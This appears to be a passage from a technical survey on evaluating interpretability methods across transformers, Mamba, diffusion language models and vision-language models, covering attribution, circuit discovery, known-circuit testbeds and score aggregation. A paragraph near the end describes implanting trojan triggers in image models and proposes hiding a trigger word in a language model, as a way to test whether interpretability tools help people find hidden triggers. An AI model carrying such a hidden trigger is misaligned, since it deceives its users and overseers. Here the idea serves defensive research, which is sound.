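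The same derivation works for any layer whose state update is linear, including the linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5. *OSDN* (2026) lists the update rules for several such layers. For example, Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a decay $\gamma_t$ at each step, so its hidden weight is the query-key product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplied by all the decays since token $j$.

Unlike ordinary attention weights, hidden weights can be negative and don't sum to one. There are also far more of them. The smallest vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while a similar ViT has three heads. These differences affect the maps. Ali and colleagues average over channels before applying attention rollout, so positive and negative weights can cancel. They also built Mamba-Attribution, a counterpart to gradient-weighted rollout.

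They tested these maps on ImageNet. The first two columns below show an accuracy-based version of ABPC (the score that compares masking in opposite orders), in percentage points. The last two show how well the maps separated objects from background.

| Method | Masking, vision Mamba | Masking, ViT | Pixel accuracy, vision Mamba | Pixel accuracy, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 16.8 | 20.1 | 67.6% | 59.7% |
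| Rollout | 23.1 | 22.9 | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Attribution with gradients | 23.0 | 32.7 | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Rollout transfers well to Mamba. Adding gradients greatly improves the masking score in the ViT but not in Mamba, so the adapted gradient method runs on Mamba but no longer outperforms rollout. Ali and colleagues also found that the patches nearest the class token had more influence in vision Mamba, so these maps partly reflect that token's position in the sequence.

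For text, the paper compares Mamba-Attribution on a 130-million-parameter film-review classifier with the corresponding method on BERT. It describes the results as comparable or occasionally better, but plots the two models separately because the scales differ. These results can't show whether Mamba-Attribution works better on text or on images.

### How MambaLRP changes relevance propagation

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes AttnLRP, to Mamba. They started by multiplying each input by its gradient. Total relevance should stay the same as it passes back through each layer, but they found three parts of Mamba where it didn't.

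1. **The activation function.** Mamba uses $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant when it computes gradients.
2. **The state update.** MambaLRP treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants. The layer is then exactly the weighted sum above, and relevance flows back in proportion to $\alpha_{ij}x_j$.
3. **The gate.** Mamba multiplies the state's output by a second signal computed from the same input, which doubles the relevance. If $y = x^2$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9, but the input times the gradient is 18. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which brings the total back to 9.

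MambaLRP uses the hidden attention weights and also propagates relevance through the gate, the convolution and the other layers. Unlike AttnLRP, it assigns no relevance to the attention weights themselves, so it doesn't explain why the model retained information about a token.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the same methods on text and images, using Mamba language models fine-tuned on four datasets and a vision Mamba trained on ImageNet. The score is again a version of ABPC, this time based on the logit of the predicted class. Scores are comparable only within a column.

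| Method | Film reviews, 130M | Film reviews, 2.8B | Medical biographies, 130M | Medical biographies, 2.8B | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1.38 | −0.68 | 1.66 | −1.91 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Rollout | 0.66 | 0.45 | 2.23 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 1.19 | 0.34 | 3.13 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 1.16 | 3.91 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

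In its developers' own tests, MambaLRP ranked first on every dataset and model size. Removing its state-update rule lowered the score by far the most on both text and images, from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on ImageNet. This is some of the better evidence that an attribution method can outperform others on both text and images for the same reason.

The other methods are less stable. Rollout scores twice as high as integrated gradients on images but beats it in only 6 of the 12 text comparisons. SmoothGrad has positive scores on all four text datasets with the 130-million-parameter model but negative scores on all four with both larger models. Comparing ImageNet with the small text model would therefore suggest that SmoothGrad fails on images, while comparing it with a larger one would suggest that it fails on text. Even when the architecture is the same, a benchmark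 needs several model sizes to show that the type of input caused a change in rank.

### Patching recurrent and hybrid models

Researchers have also applied patching and circuit methods to Mamba. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) list earlier studies that adapted causal tracing of facts and edge attribution patching on the IOI task. Their own experiments show that the choice of what to edit can determine the result.

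Jiang and Zhang studied the gate that controls how strongly each token writes to the state. In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share one gate. They selected heads whose gates responded strongly to the token that marks the start of a text. Suppressing these heads' outputs changed the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats (units of log-probability), but perturbing the gate signal used to select them changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. A learned bias still sets the gate when its input is zero, so the second intervention tests the importance of the gate's response to each token, not of the gate itself.

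Suppressing a second set of heads did at least as much damage, although it shared only 13 heads with the first set of 254. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, selecting units by their gates did identify the ones that mattered. A readable signal can therefore mark the important components in one version of Mamba but not in another. A benchmark that accepted only one set of Mamba-2 heads as correct would penalise a method for finding the other.

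Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a more general problem when they studied MambaVision, an image classifier that uses both Mamba and attention blocks. They replaced one block's output with its average over a set of images and measured the fall in accuracy. For comparison, they made a change of exactly the same size at the same place but shuffled its channels, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

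In the smallest MambaVision, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost as much. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.04 to 0.02 points. In two attention-only models, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than shuffling did, so the test can detect a difference. The contrast is partly because single MambaVision blocks matter so little. Removing all the Mamba blocks or all the attention blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals, far more than shuffled changes did.

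An ordinary ablation ranking for MambaVision would mostly show which positions are fragile. Block type is also tied to depth, because the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage. Shuffled changes are easy to add, and a benchmark should include them for every architecture, along with tests on groups of blocks.

Newer steering results for recurrent models look stronger than those from 2024 but are harder to interpret. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks from amplifying selected parts of one layer. In the main Mamba model, however, the method selected 668 of 768 candidate parts, which is closer to amplifying the whole layer than to steering a particular concept.

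Replacing the MLP blocks with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs, can also complicate patching. Barez and colleagues point out that a patch can change which experts later layers select, so it is hard to separate the patch's own effect from the effect of the new selection.

### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models have attention, but they start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each position can attend to tokens on both sides. Every patching or attention score is therefore specific to a particular step and pattern of masks. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) plots how a token's attention changes between steps. The number of masks can also indicate the answer's length, so *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) uses only questions with one-token answers.

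*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) adapts causal tracing to LLaDA-8B by masking the subject of a fact instead of adding noise to it. The model is trained on masked text, so this avoids the objection that the input is unnatural, but it still supplies no competing answer. Restoring the first layer's attention and the next eight MLP blocks recovered 94% of the lost probability. Restoring the first layer's attention alone recovered 24%, mostly by moving information from the words for the relation (such as "plays the sport of") to the subject. A left-to-right model can't move information this way when the relation comes after the subject.

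When they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, they also saw what looked like a second important site late in the network, but no single MLP layer there recovered more than about 3%. Different window widths can create an apparent difference between architectures, so the patched window has to be the same width for both.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) uses a better-controlled design. Kong, Lee and Jo ran EAP-IG on two left-to-right models and on the diffusion models that other researchers had made by training them further. Both inputs in a pair had the same masks and differed only in the visible words, and both models had to solve every example.

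On IOI, the 1,000 highest-scoring edges had an overlap (IoU) of 0.19 in one pair of models and 0.09 in the other, and the average depth of the important components moved one to three layers later. On a puzzle that requires planning a whole sum to reach a target, the overlap was at most 0.03, and the average depth moved from around layer 17 to layer 5. Kong and colleagues don't claim that these edges form complete circuits, and the further training changed the data as well as the way the models generate text. The results show that EAP-IG runs on diffusion models, but they don't show how it ranks against other methods on those models.

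### Recording methods that do not apply

Most methods for probing and steering need only a residual stream, while attention attribution depends much more on the architecture.

| Method | What it needs | Mamba or RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, steering vectors, logit and tuned lenses | A residual stream, and an output vocabulary for the lenses | Runs unchanged |
| Patching the residual state | A residual stream and paired inputs | Runs unchanged |
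| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | Gradients at the input | Runs unchanged |
| Patching heads, EAP | Components with separate outputs | Needs new units, such as channels |
| Attention maps, rollout | Attention weights | Not applicable, but hidden attention can stand in |
| AttnLRP | A rule for every type of layer | Needs new rules, as in MambaLRP |
| State steering, state patching | A recurrent state | Runs here, but not on ordinary transformers |

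A benchmark should use "not applicable" only when the thing a method reads or edits doesn't exist in the model. If someone could run the method but hasn't, or if the run crashed, the entry should be "not run" with the reason. A method that runs and finds nothing should get its real score, even if that is zero.

Results tables should list adapted methods under their own names and in separate rows. Rollout on hidden attention uses signed weights from hundreds of channels, so its score doesn't belong in the row for ordinary rollout. For hybrid models, the table should also give the share of layers that the method covers. In a model with three linear-attention layers for every standard one, a map of the standard attention weights covers only a quarter of the attention layers.

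Blank entries should not count as zeros, and averages should not silently skip them. Suppose method A scores 0.80 on a language model and 0.80 on a ViT but doesn't apply to Mamba, while method B scores 0.75, 0.75 and 0.40 on the three models. Counting the blank as zero puts A behind, at 0.53 against 0.63. Skipping it puts A far ahead, at 0.80 against 0.63, but only because A's average leaves out the hardest model. The scores only support a comparison on the two models where both methods ran, and there A leads by 0.05.

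## Checking methods against known mechanisms and human judgement

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour. Other circuits might reproduce it equally well, and the score doesn't identify which one the model uses.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit, and 85 had perfect accuracy when run alone. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. Interchange interventions didn't identify a single explanation either, because both candidate algorithms they tested fitted perfectly, in 159 different places altogether. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number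 of explanations, so models that do many tasks may be less ambiguous, but nobody can check this by enumerating the circuits of a large model.

Faithfulness can also rank circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took pairs of equally large circuits that the same discovery method had found in a pretrained language model. They measured which of the two came closer to the full model's behaviour on 100 new prompts. Depending on the method, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs. The average loss was only 1 to 2 percentage points, which is hard to detect with 100 prompts. But when they edited a manually identified circuit for comparing years and used zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs, and the average loss was 26 points, which noise can't explain.

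They also tested ten models with known circuits. In nine of them, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the full model's answers more often on average than the true circuit did, and in the tenth the two tied. Matching the model's behaviour, even on new prompts, is therefore not enough to identify the true mechanism.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made transformers with known mechanisms by computing the weights directly from a program. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Their main example reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "x a c x", the right output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

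1. Trace the program into a graph. Here the first operation marks each "x", and the second averages those marks over the tokens so far.
2. List the values that each operation could produce.
3. Turn each operation into a block. Operations on single tokens become MLP blocks, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
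5. Give each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. The true circuit runs through the first MLP layer and the second attention layer, so a method that highlights either of the other two is wrong.

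Unlike trained models, such models have mostly zero weights and activations, and their variables never share dimensions. A method could do well just by finding the weights and activations that aren't zero.

### Training a model around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, kept the programs but obtained the weights by gradient descent. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, and then trained the transformer on three objectives:

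- **Behaviour.** The model gives the right answer when nobody intervenes.
- **Interchange.** Swapping in an assigned component's activation from another input changes the answer exactly as it would in the program.
- **Strictness.** Doing the same to an unassigned component changes nothing.

Earlier work had used only the first two. Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components then performed part of the computation, so the supposed circuit wasn't the whole mechanism.

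InterpBench contains 86 of these models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. The known circuits are a slightly imperfect reference, because replacing components outside them with zeros still changed the output. The strictness objective lets those components contribute a constant, and Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true".

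### Scoring edges against the answer key

With a known circuit, a benchmark can score a method's list of edges directly. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random edge from the circuit has a higher score than a random edge from outside it:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the circuit edge scores higher}}{\text{circuit edges}\times\text{other edges}}$$

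Suppose a model has six edges. The two in the circuit score 0.9 and 0.4, and the other four score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first circuit edge scores higher than all four of the others, and the second scores higher than three. That is seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tied pair would count as half.

AUROC requires no choice of circuit size, but it can make a method look better than it is when circuit edges are rare. If 20 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit and 98 wrong edges outrank all of them, the AUROC is still 0.90, yet 83% of the top 118 edges are wrong. A benchmark should also report precision, the share of the selected edges that are correct.

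*MIB* includes one column of this kind, from a single model trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44, so gaps of a few hundredths probably mean little here. Even so, the ranking is quite different from the faithfulness results, where EAP-IG-inputs was the strongest baseline and average activations did badly on GPT-2.

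Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored surprisingly low, at 0.28, because they ran it on too few examples, but noise should pull a score towards 0.5. A systematic cause is more likely, such as edges that push against the right answer getting negative scores and therefore ranking last.

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on 16 of their own models. ACDC, the sequential search, did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG, and plain EAP did poorly. Żukowska and colleagues also found that a sequential search did better than EAP in ViTs, which weakens the case that images reverse the ranking. However, Gupta and colleagues' text models may put EAP at an unfair disadvantage, as explained below.

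### Known answers for input attribution

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pair synthetic tabular data with small networks whose weights they set by hand. Each network isolates one behaviour, so most have a known correct score for every input. One network tests cases where zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of zero. Multiplying inputs by their gradients is designed to fail this test, because it always gives a zero input a score of zero. This method had a mean squared error of 11.9, whereas integrated gradients had an error of zero.

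The tests also exposed a software fault. A popular library's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where the error should have been zero. Applying the normalisation step to the logits, as DeepLIFT's developers recommend, reduced the error to zero. Researchers who adapt attribution methods to VLMs for a benchmark, as Ky and colleagues did, could first use tests like these to catch mistakes.

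Only the table networks are hand-built. For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. In the more reliable of two versions, removing one token at a time gave the trigger a perfect score of 1.00. Sampled Shapley values scored 0.67, and integrated gradients, which had done well on film reviews in *M4*, scored only 0.04. Lee and colleagues point out that a straight path between two word embeddings passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

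One image test used classifiers trained on shapes pasted onto textured backgrounds. When the background gave no clue to the answer, integrated gradients placed 95% of its attribution on the shape in a convolutional network and 68% in a vision transformer (ViT). The background may actually have influenced the ViT, so the gap could come from the model rather than the method.

### What exists for images and VLMs

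Other image testbeds control which parts of the input matter. *FunnyBirds* (2023) has 50 synthetic bird species, each defined by its beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, any of which the experimenter can remove. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compared ten methods on questions about computer-drawn scenes, using networks that predate today's VLMs. GridVQA-X, described earlier, plants a shortcut in a multimodal model.

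A labelled object provides a weaker test of an interpretability method than a planted mechanism does. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) uses ordinary photographs, for which GPT-4o wrote a question and named the object that a model should focus on. But if a model recognises a kettle from the surrounding kitchen, as Lan and colleagues' results suggest it might, a method that correctly highlights the kitchen would score lower.

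All of these testbeds specify which inputs are relevant but not which circuit processes them. The closest image counterpart to InterpBench is a network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The network takes four handwritten digits as input, and one digit indicates which of the other three to report. Interchange training encourages a separate part of the network to represent each digit, but it had no strictness objective, so components outside those parts may also contribute to the output.

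Nobody seems to have published a testbed with known circuits for a ViT or a VLM, so Żukowska and colleagues had to check their ViT circuits without known circuits to compare them with.

Gupta and colleagues' training method should work on a ViT, since it needs only heads, MLP blocks and pairs of inputs. The most useful version for a benchmark across text and images would train a small text model and a small ViT to contain the same counting circuit. If AUROC were then lower for images than for text, a different counting mechanism couldn't be the cause. The ViT would need extra components to recognise the objects, and the program could treat recognition as a single step, as the digit network does.

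The random-weight control already suggested for probes can be used with any method and architecture, though it is a cruder check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution, probes, SAEs and circuit methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people.

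### Do results on artificial models carry over?

A method may behave differently on a designed model than on an ordinarily trained one. Gupta and colleagues argue that their models resemble natural ones. In the layer they plot, the weights have nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained transformer. When they ablated the components that ACDC rejected, their models' accuracy also tracked that of natural models more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's models did.

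This is a fair reply to the complaint about Tracr, but the models' resemblance to ordinary ones is limited. They are tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. Their gradients are also very small, possibly because training continued until they passed every intervention test, and these small gradients may be why EAP did badly. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst case, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models won't be faithful on large ones. The small gradients weaken that argument, because EAP could be failing for a reason that doesn't arise in ordinary models.

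Artificial models can be easier or harder test cases than natural ones. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by discovery methods, and the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 18% of pairs in pretrained models and 9% of pairs in InterpBench's artificial models. Lee and colleagues found that the artificial version was harder for networks in which one feature cancels another. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on a trained one, perhaps because training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. A failure on an artificial model is a good reason to look for a bug or a weakness, but it shouldn't disqualify a method by itself.

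### Asking people where a feature fires

Another outside check is whether people can understand what a method finds. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using SAE features from six ViTs. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, trained for general use.

Earlier studies asked people to choose which of two images activates a feature. Colin and colleagues showed that people could pass this test by elimination. Even when the example images carried almost no information about the feature, participants chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another. Subtracting these baselines reversed the models' ranking.

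Their own protocols use open responses, so participants have no options to eliminate. In both, participants see a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with heatmaps showing where it fires. The localizability test asks them to click where the feature will fire in a new photograph. The semanticity test asks them to describe the feature in words and rate their confidence. CLIP scores how well the description matches the photographs (plausibility), and a sentence encoder measures how similar different people's descriptions are (agreement).

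About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The two localizability columns show how the same clicks score against heatmaps from two methods, RISE and HSIC.

| Model | Localizability, RISE | Localizability, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
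| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below the same-sized supervised ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Accuracy on standard vision tasks didn't predict these scores. Features that fired in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand.

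The finding rests on one size-matched supervised model, so it is weak evidence about foundation models in general. The lead over CLIP and DINOv3 also shrinks from about 6 points to about 1.5 when the heatmaps come from HSIC. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for ImageNet classification, which may suit models trained on labels.

Localizability also has a scoring quirk, because chance is lower for concentrated features. A click on a pixel of average heat scores 50, which is treated as chance. But if 80% of pixels are cooler than average, as in a heatmap with one small hot spot, a random click scores about 35. This probably lowers the supervised ViT-B's score, so it doesn't explain that model's lead.

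### Could the same tests run on text?

Both tests could be adapted to text. For localizability, participants would see passages that activate a feature, then click the word in a new passage where they expect it to activate. The experimenter could score the click against the feature's activation at each token. But language models often store information on a later token, such as a colon or a full stop, while a reader would click the meaningful word. Scoring whole phrases would help. Lucky clicks are also more likely in a short sentence, so text and images would each need their own measured chance level.

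Semanticity is easier to transfer between text and vision because agreement compares only people's descriptions, so the same sentence encoder can score it for both kinds of feature. Plausibility scores wouldn't be comparable, because matching a description to a passage is a different measurement from matching it to a photograph. An automated judge like the one in *LatentLens* could extend either test to more features, once its judgements have been checked against people's.

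High scores in human studies show that people can form a shared, usable idea of a feature, but not that the idea is right or that the model uses the feature as people imagine. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement. Even in randomly initialised transformers, SAEs find features that look interpretable, so a human study should include some of these features as a control.

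A stricter test gives people a question with a known answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that change the output, in image models. They propose judging interpretability tools by whether the tools help people discover the triggers. Researchers could build a matched version by hiding a trigger word in a language model and a trigger patch in a ViT, then counting how many participants find each one using a given method.

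## Combining scores across models and modalities

A matched suite gives each method a separate score for every model, task and type of input. Researchers have to combine these scores to say that one method beats another, or that a ranking carries over from text to images. The formula they choose can affect which method ranks first.

### Different floors and ceilings

A score of 0.55 is good if random rankings get 0.45 and no method can exceed 0.60, but poor if random rankings get 0.50 and good methods reach 0.95. The scores of random baselines vary even between similar models. In Ky and colleagues' tests on RePOPE, random attribution had a synergy score of 0.022 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.055 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.126 on InternVL. AttnLRP scored 0.032 on LLaVA-1.5, which is better than random attribution on that model, but random attribution scored almost four times as high on InternVL.

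The usual correction is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{random}}$$

so that a random method gets 0 and the best possible method gets 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Text | Vision | VLM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| Ceiling | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.60 | |
| Method A, raw | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | **0.650** |
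| Method B, raw | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.640 |
| Method A, normalised | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.619 |
| Method B, normalised | 0.786 | 0.750 | 0.350 | **0.629** |

A leads on the raw mean and B on the normalised mean. Normalising divides each gap between A and B by the available range, because the random score cancels out. That range is 0.70 for text and 0.20 for vision and the VLM, so the same raw gap counts 3.5 times as much on those two as on text, and noise grows by the same factor.

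B's lead depends heavily on the ceiling. If the true ceiling for vision were 0.68 instead of 0.65, A would lead by 0.597 to 0.596. Few benchmarks could estimate a ceiling that precisely. AUROC has a known maximum of 1, but *MIB* gives no bounds for CPR in a realistic network. If the ceiling is the best score so far, each new record changes the older methods' normalised scores and possibly their order. A planted circuit isn't a safe ceiling either, because in Geng and colleagues' tests EAP-IG's circuits often matched the full model better than the true circuit did.

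*MIB*'s leaderboard avoids ceilings by passing each score through a logistic function before averaging. This stops one large value from dominating the average, but it doesn't correct for the floor. It also compresses CMD scores from the range 0 (perfect) to 0.75 (random) into the range 0.50 to 0.68.

Klein and colleagues object to averaging normalised scores because some metrics are unbounded or skewed, and because an average hides disagreement between metrics. They take the median score for each combination of model and dataset, average the medians for each metric, then rank the methods. They report each method's average rank and the standard deviation of its ranks.

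Averaging ranks does not require a ceiling, but it discards the size of each gap, and the result depends on which other methods are included. In the example, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Adding a third method that scores 0.58 on vision and comes last elsewhere would leave A and B tied at 1.67.

A and B are too close to rank. A benchmark should report how far each method scores above random for every type of input, and name an overall winner only if the ranking stays the same under any plausible ceiling. It should also omit the normalised score when the range is close to zero, as Seth and colleagues' toolkit, CircuitKIT, does for faithfulness.

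### How much rank agreement is enough?

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of $n$ methods by counting the pairs that are in the same order in both ($C$) and the pairs that are in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

With five methods, a Kendall's tau of 0.6 between two rankings is weak evidence of transfer. Five methods make 10 pairs, and tau is 0.6 when the rankings agree on the order of 8 pairs and disagree on 2. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 14 agree with a given order at least this well, so the one-sided p-value is 14/120 and the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.23.

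With five methods, Kendall's tau between two rankings has a p-value below 0.05 only if the rankings are identical. With four, even identical rankings give a p-value of 0.083. With ten, a tau of 0.6 gives a p-value of 0.017. Comparing only a handful of methods therefore can't establish whether a ranking transfers.

The choice of methods can also inflate tau. If three good methods rank in opposite orders on text and images, but two broken ones come fourth and fifth on both, tau is still 0.4. Closely related methods, such as the two versions of EAP-IG, are also a problem because they tend to rank near each other, while the p-value is calculated as if every order were equally likely.

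A text-image tau also needs a reference point, and *MIB*'s CPR scores provide one for seven methods. These are EAP with two kinds of replacement activation, two versions of EAP-IG, two methods that score components instead of edges, and information flow routes, which score edges by the similarity of the vectors at their two ends.

| Comparison, text only | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 | 0.71 |
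| MCQA, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2, IOI and MCQA | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1, IOI and MCQA | −0.05 |

Changing the task within one language model can thus remove all agreement between method rankings. In Llama-3.1, the two component methods rank fifth and sixth on IOI but first and second on MCQA, and they also lead MCQA on the private test set. A study that compared IOI on a language model with object recognition on a ViT could find a tau near zero from the change of task alone. This is a strong argument for matching tasks and for reporting the tau between two halves of the text data alongside the text-image tau.

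### Separating the method from the model and the items

Adding interaction terms to a mixed-effects model like Ky and colleagues' makes it possible to estimate whether a method's advantage depends on the type of input. For method $m$, input type $c$, model family $k$, dataset $j$ and item $n$, one version is

$$\text{score} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \gamma_{mc} + f_k + g_{mck} + d_j + i_n + \text{noise}$$

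Here $\alpha_m$ is method $m$'s overall advantage, and $\beta_c$ is how high all methods score on input type $c$. The interaction $\gamma_{mc}$ is the term relevant to transfer, because it is the extra advantage or disadvantage that method $m$ has on input type $c$. In the invented example, A's normalised lead over B is 0.07 on text, −0.25 on vision and 0.15 on the VLM, so the average lead of −0.01 does not describe any of the three.

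The last few terms deal with scores that aren't independent:

- **Item.** Every method runs on the same items, so a hard item lowers all their scores. The text and image versions of an item should share one term.
- **Dataset.** Items from one dataset share a style and often a template. The advantage itself can vary too. Gradient-weighted rollout beat random attribution by 0.013 on RePOPE but by about 0.04 on the other two datasets. Templates may need their own term, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* runs circuit discovery separately for each one.
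- **Model family.** Two sizes of Qwen3-VL share much of their design and training, so they aren't two independent tests. The term $f_k$ covers how high a family scores in general, and $g_{mck}$ covers how far a method's result in that family departs from the usual pattern.

Leaving out $g_{mck}$ makes the results look far too certain. For example, if A's lead over B is larger on images than on text by 0.10, −0.02 and 0.07 in three families, the average is 0.05, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.2. Testing thousands more items would measure each family more precisely but would not reduce the real differences between them. With the same average and spread, it would take about nine families for the interval to exclude zero.

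Three model families are too few to estimate how much results vary between families, so a small study should report each family's result separately. Language models and ViTs each take only one type of input, so for them the formula also can't separate the effect of the input type from the effect of the model.

### Tuning, compute and repeated runs

Methods rarely get equal tuning. *MIB* tried six values of one setting for a method that learns which edges to remove, but fixed EAP-IG at five gradient steps. Klein and colleagues adjusted settings by looking at the heatmaps, to avoid tuning on the metrics. Each method should get the same number of trials on the same validation items. To test transfer from text to images, it helps to report image results both with the settings that worked best on text and after retuning. The first result shows whether the method works on images with its text settings,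 and the second shows whether it can work on images at all.

Compute requirements differ much more. On IOI in GPT-2, Seth and colleagues needed between 25 and 140 seconds to run discovery and evaluation for each of five methods, and 3,322 seconds for ACDC. *MIB* left out runs that would have taken over a week, and one learned-mask method didn't fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger models. A benchmark should report compute time and memory use next to the score.

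Repeated runs matter because the circuits found change with the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* repeated discovery on 100 resampled datasets and found an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.56 between circuits, compared with 0.80 after paraphrasing the prompts. The paraphrasing figure covers only two of the three tasks. Some of the circuits had fewer than ten edges, so changing a single edge could lower the overlap a lot. The paper tentatively suggests at least 100 resamples and an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. At Seth and colleagues' speeds, 100 repeats would take 2.4 hours for EAP-IG and 92 hours for ACDC.

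Private test sets need new images as well as new words. The private images should have different backgrounds and drawing styles from the public ones, and some of their edits should come from a different editing tool. Researchers can upload a circuit without seeing the private items because it covers a whole task. A heatmap covers only one input, so researchers using heatmap methods would have to upload code for the organisers to run.

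### Toolkits

In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced VLM-Lens, an open toolkit for VLMs, and described most earlier general toolkits as text-only or vision-only. Among open toolkits for text models, *nnterp* (2025) adds common names and validation checks to NNsight while keeping each model's original Hugging Face code, and *Interpreto* (2025) collects attribution and concept methods.

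| Toolkit | Models | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Text, with vision only after substantial extra setup | Access to activations through standard hooks |
| NNsight with *nnterp* | Hugging Face transformers | Access to activations in the original code |
| CircuitKIT | Text models that TransformerLens 2 can load | 13 circuit methods, six of them tested across model families |
| *Interpreto* | Hugging Face text models | Attribution, concept explanations and metrics |
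| Prisma | Vision transformers | Access to activations and patching |
| VLM-Lens | 16 base VLMs and over 30 variants | Saved activations from any layer, for probing |

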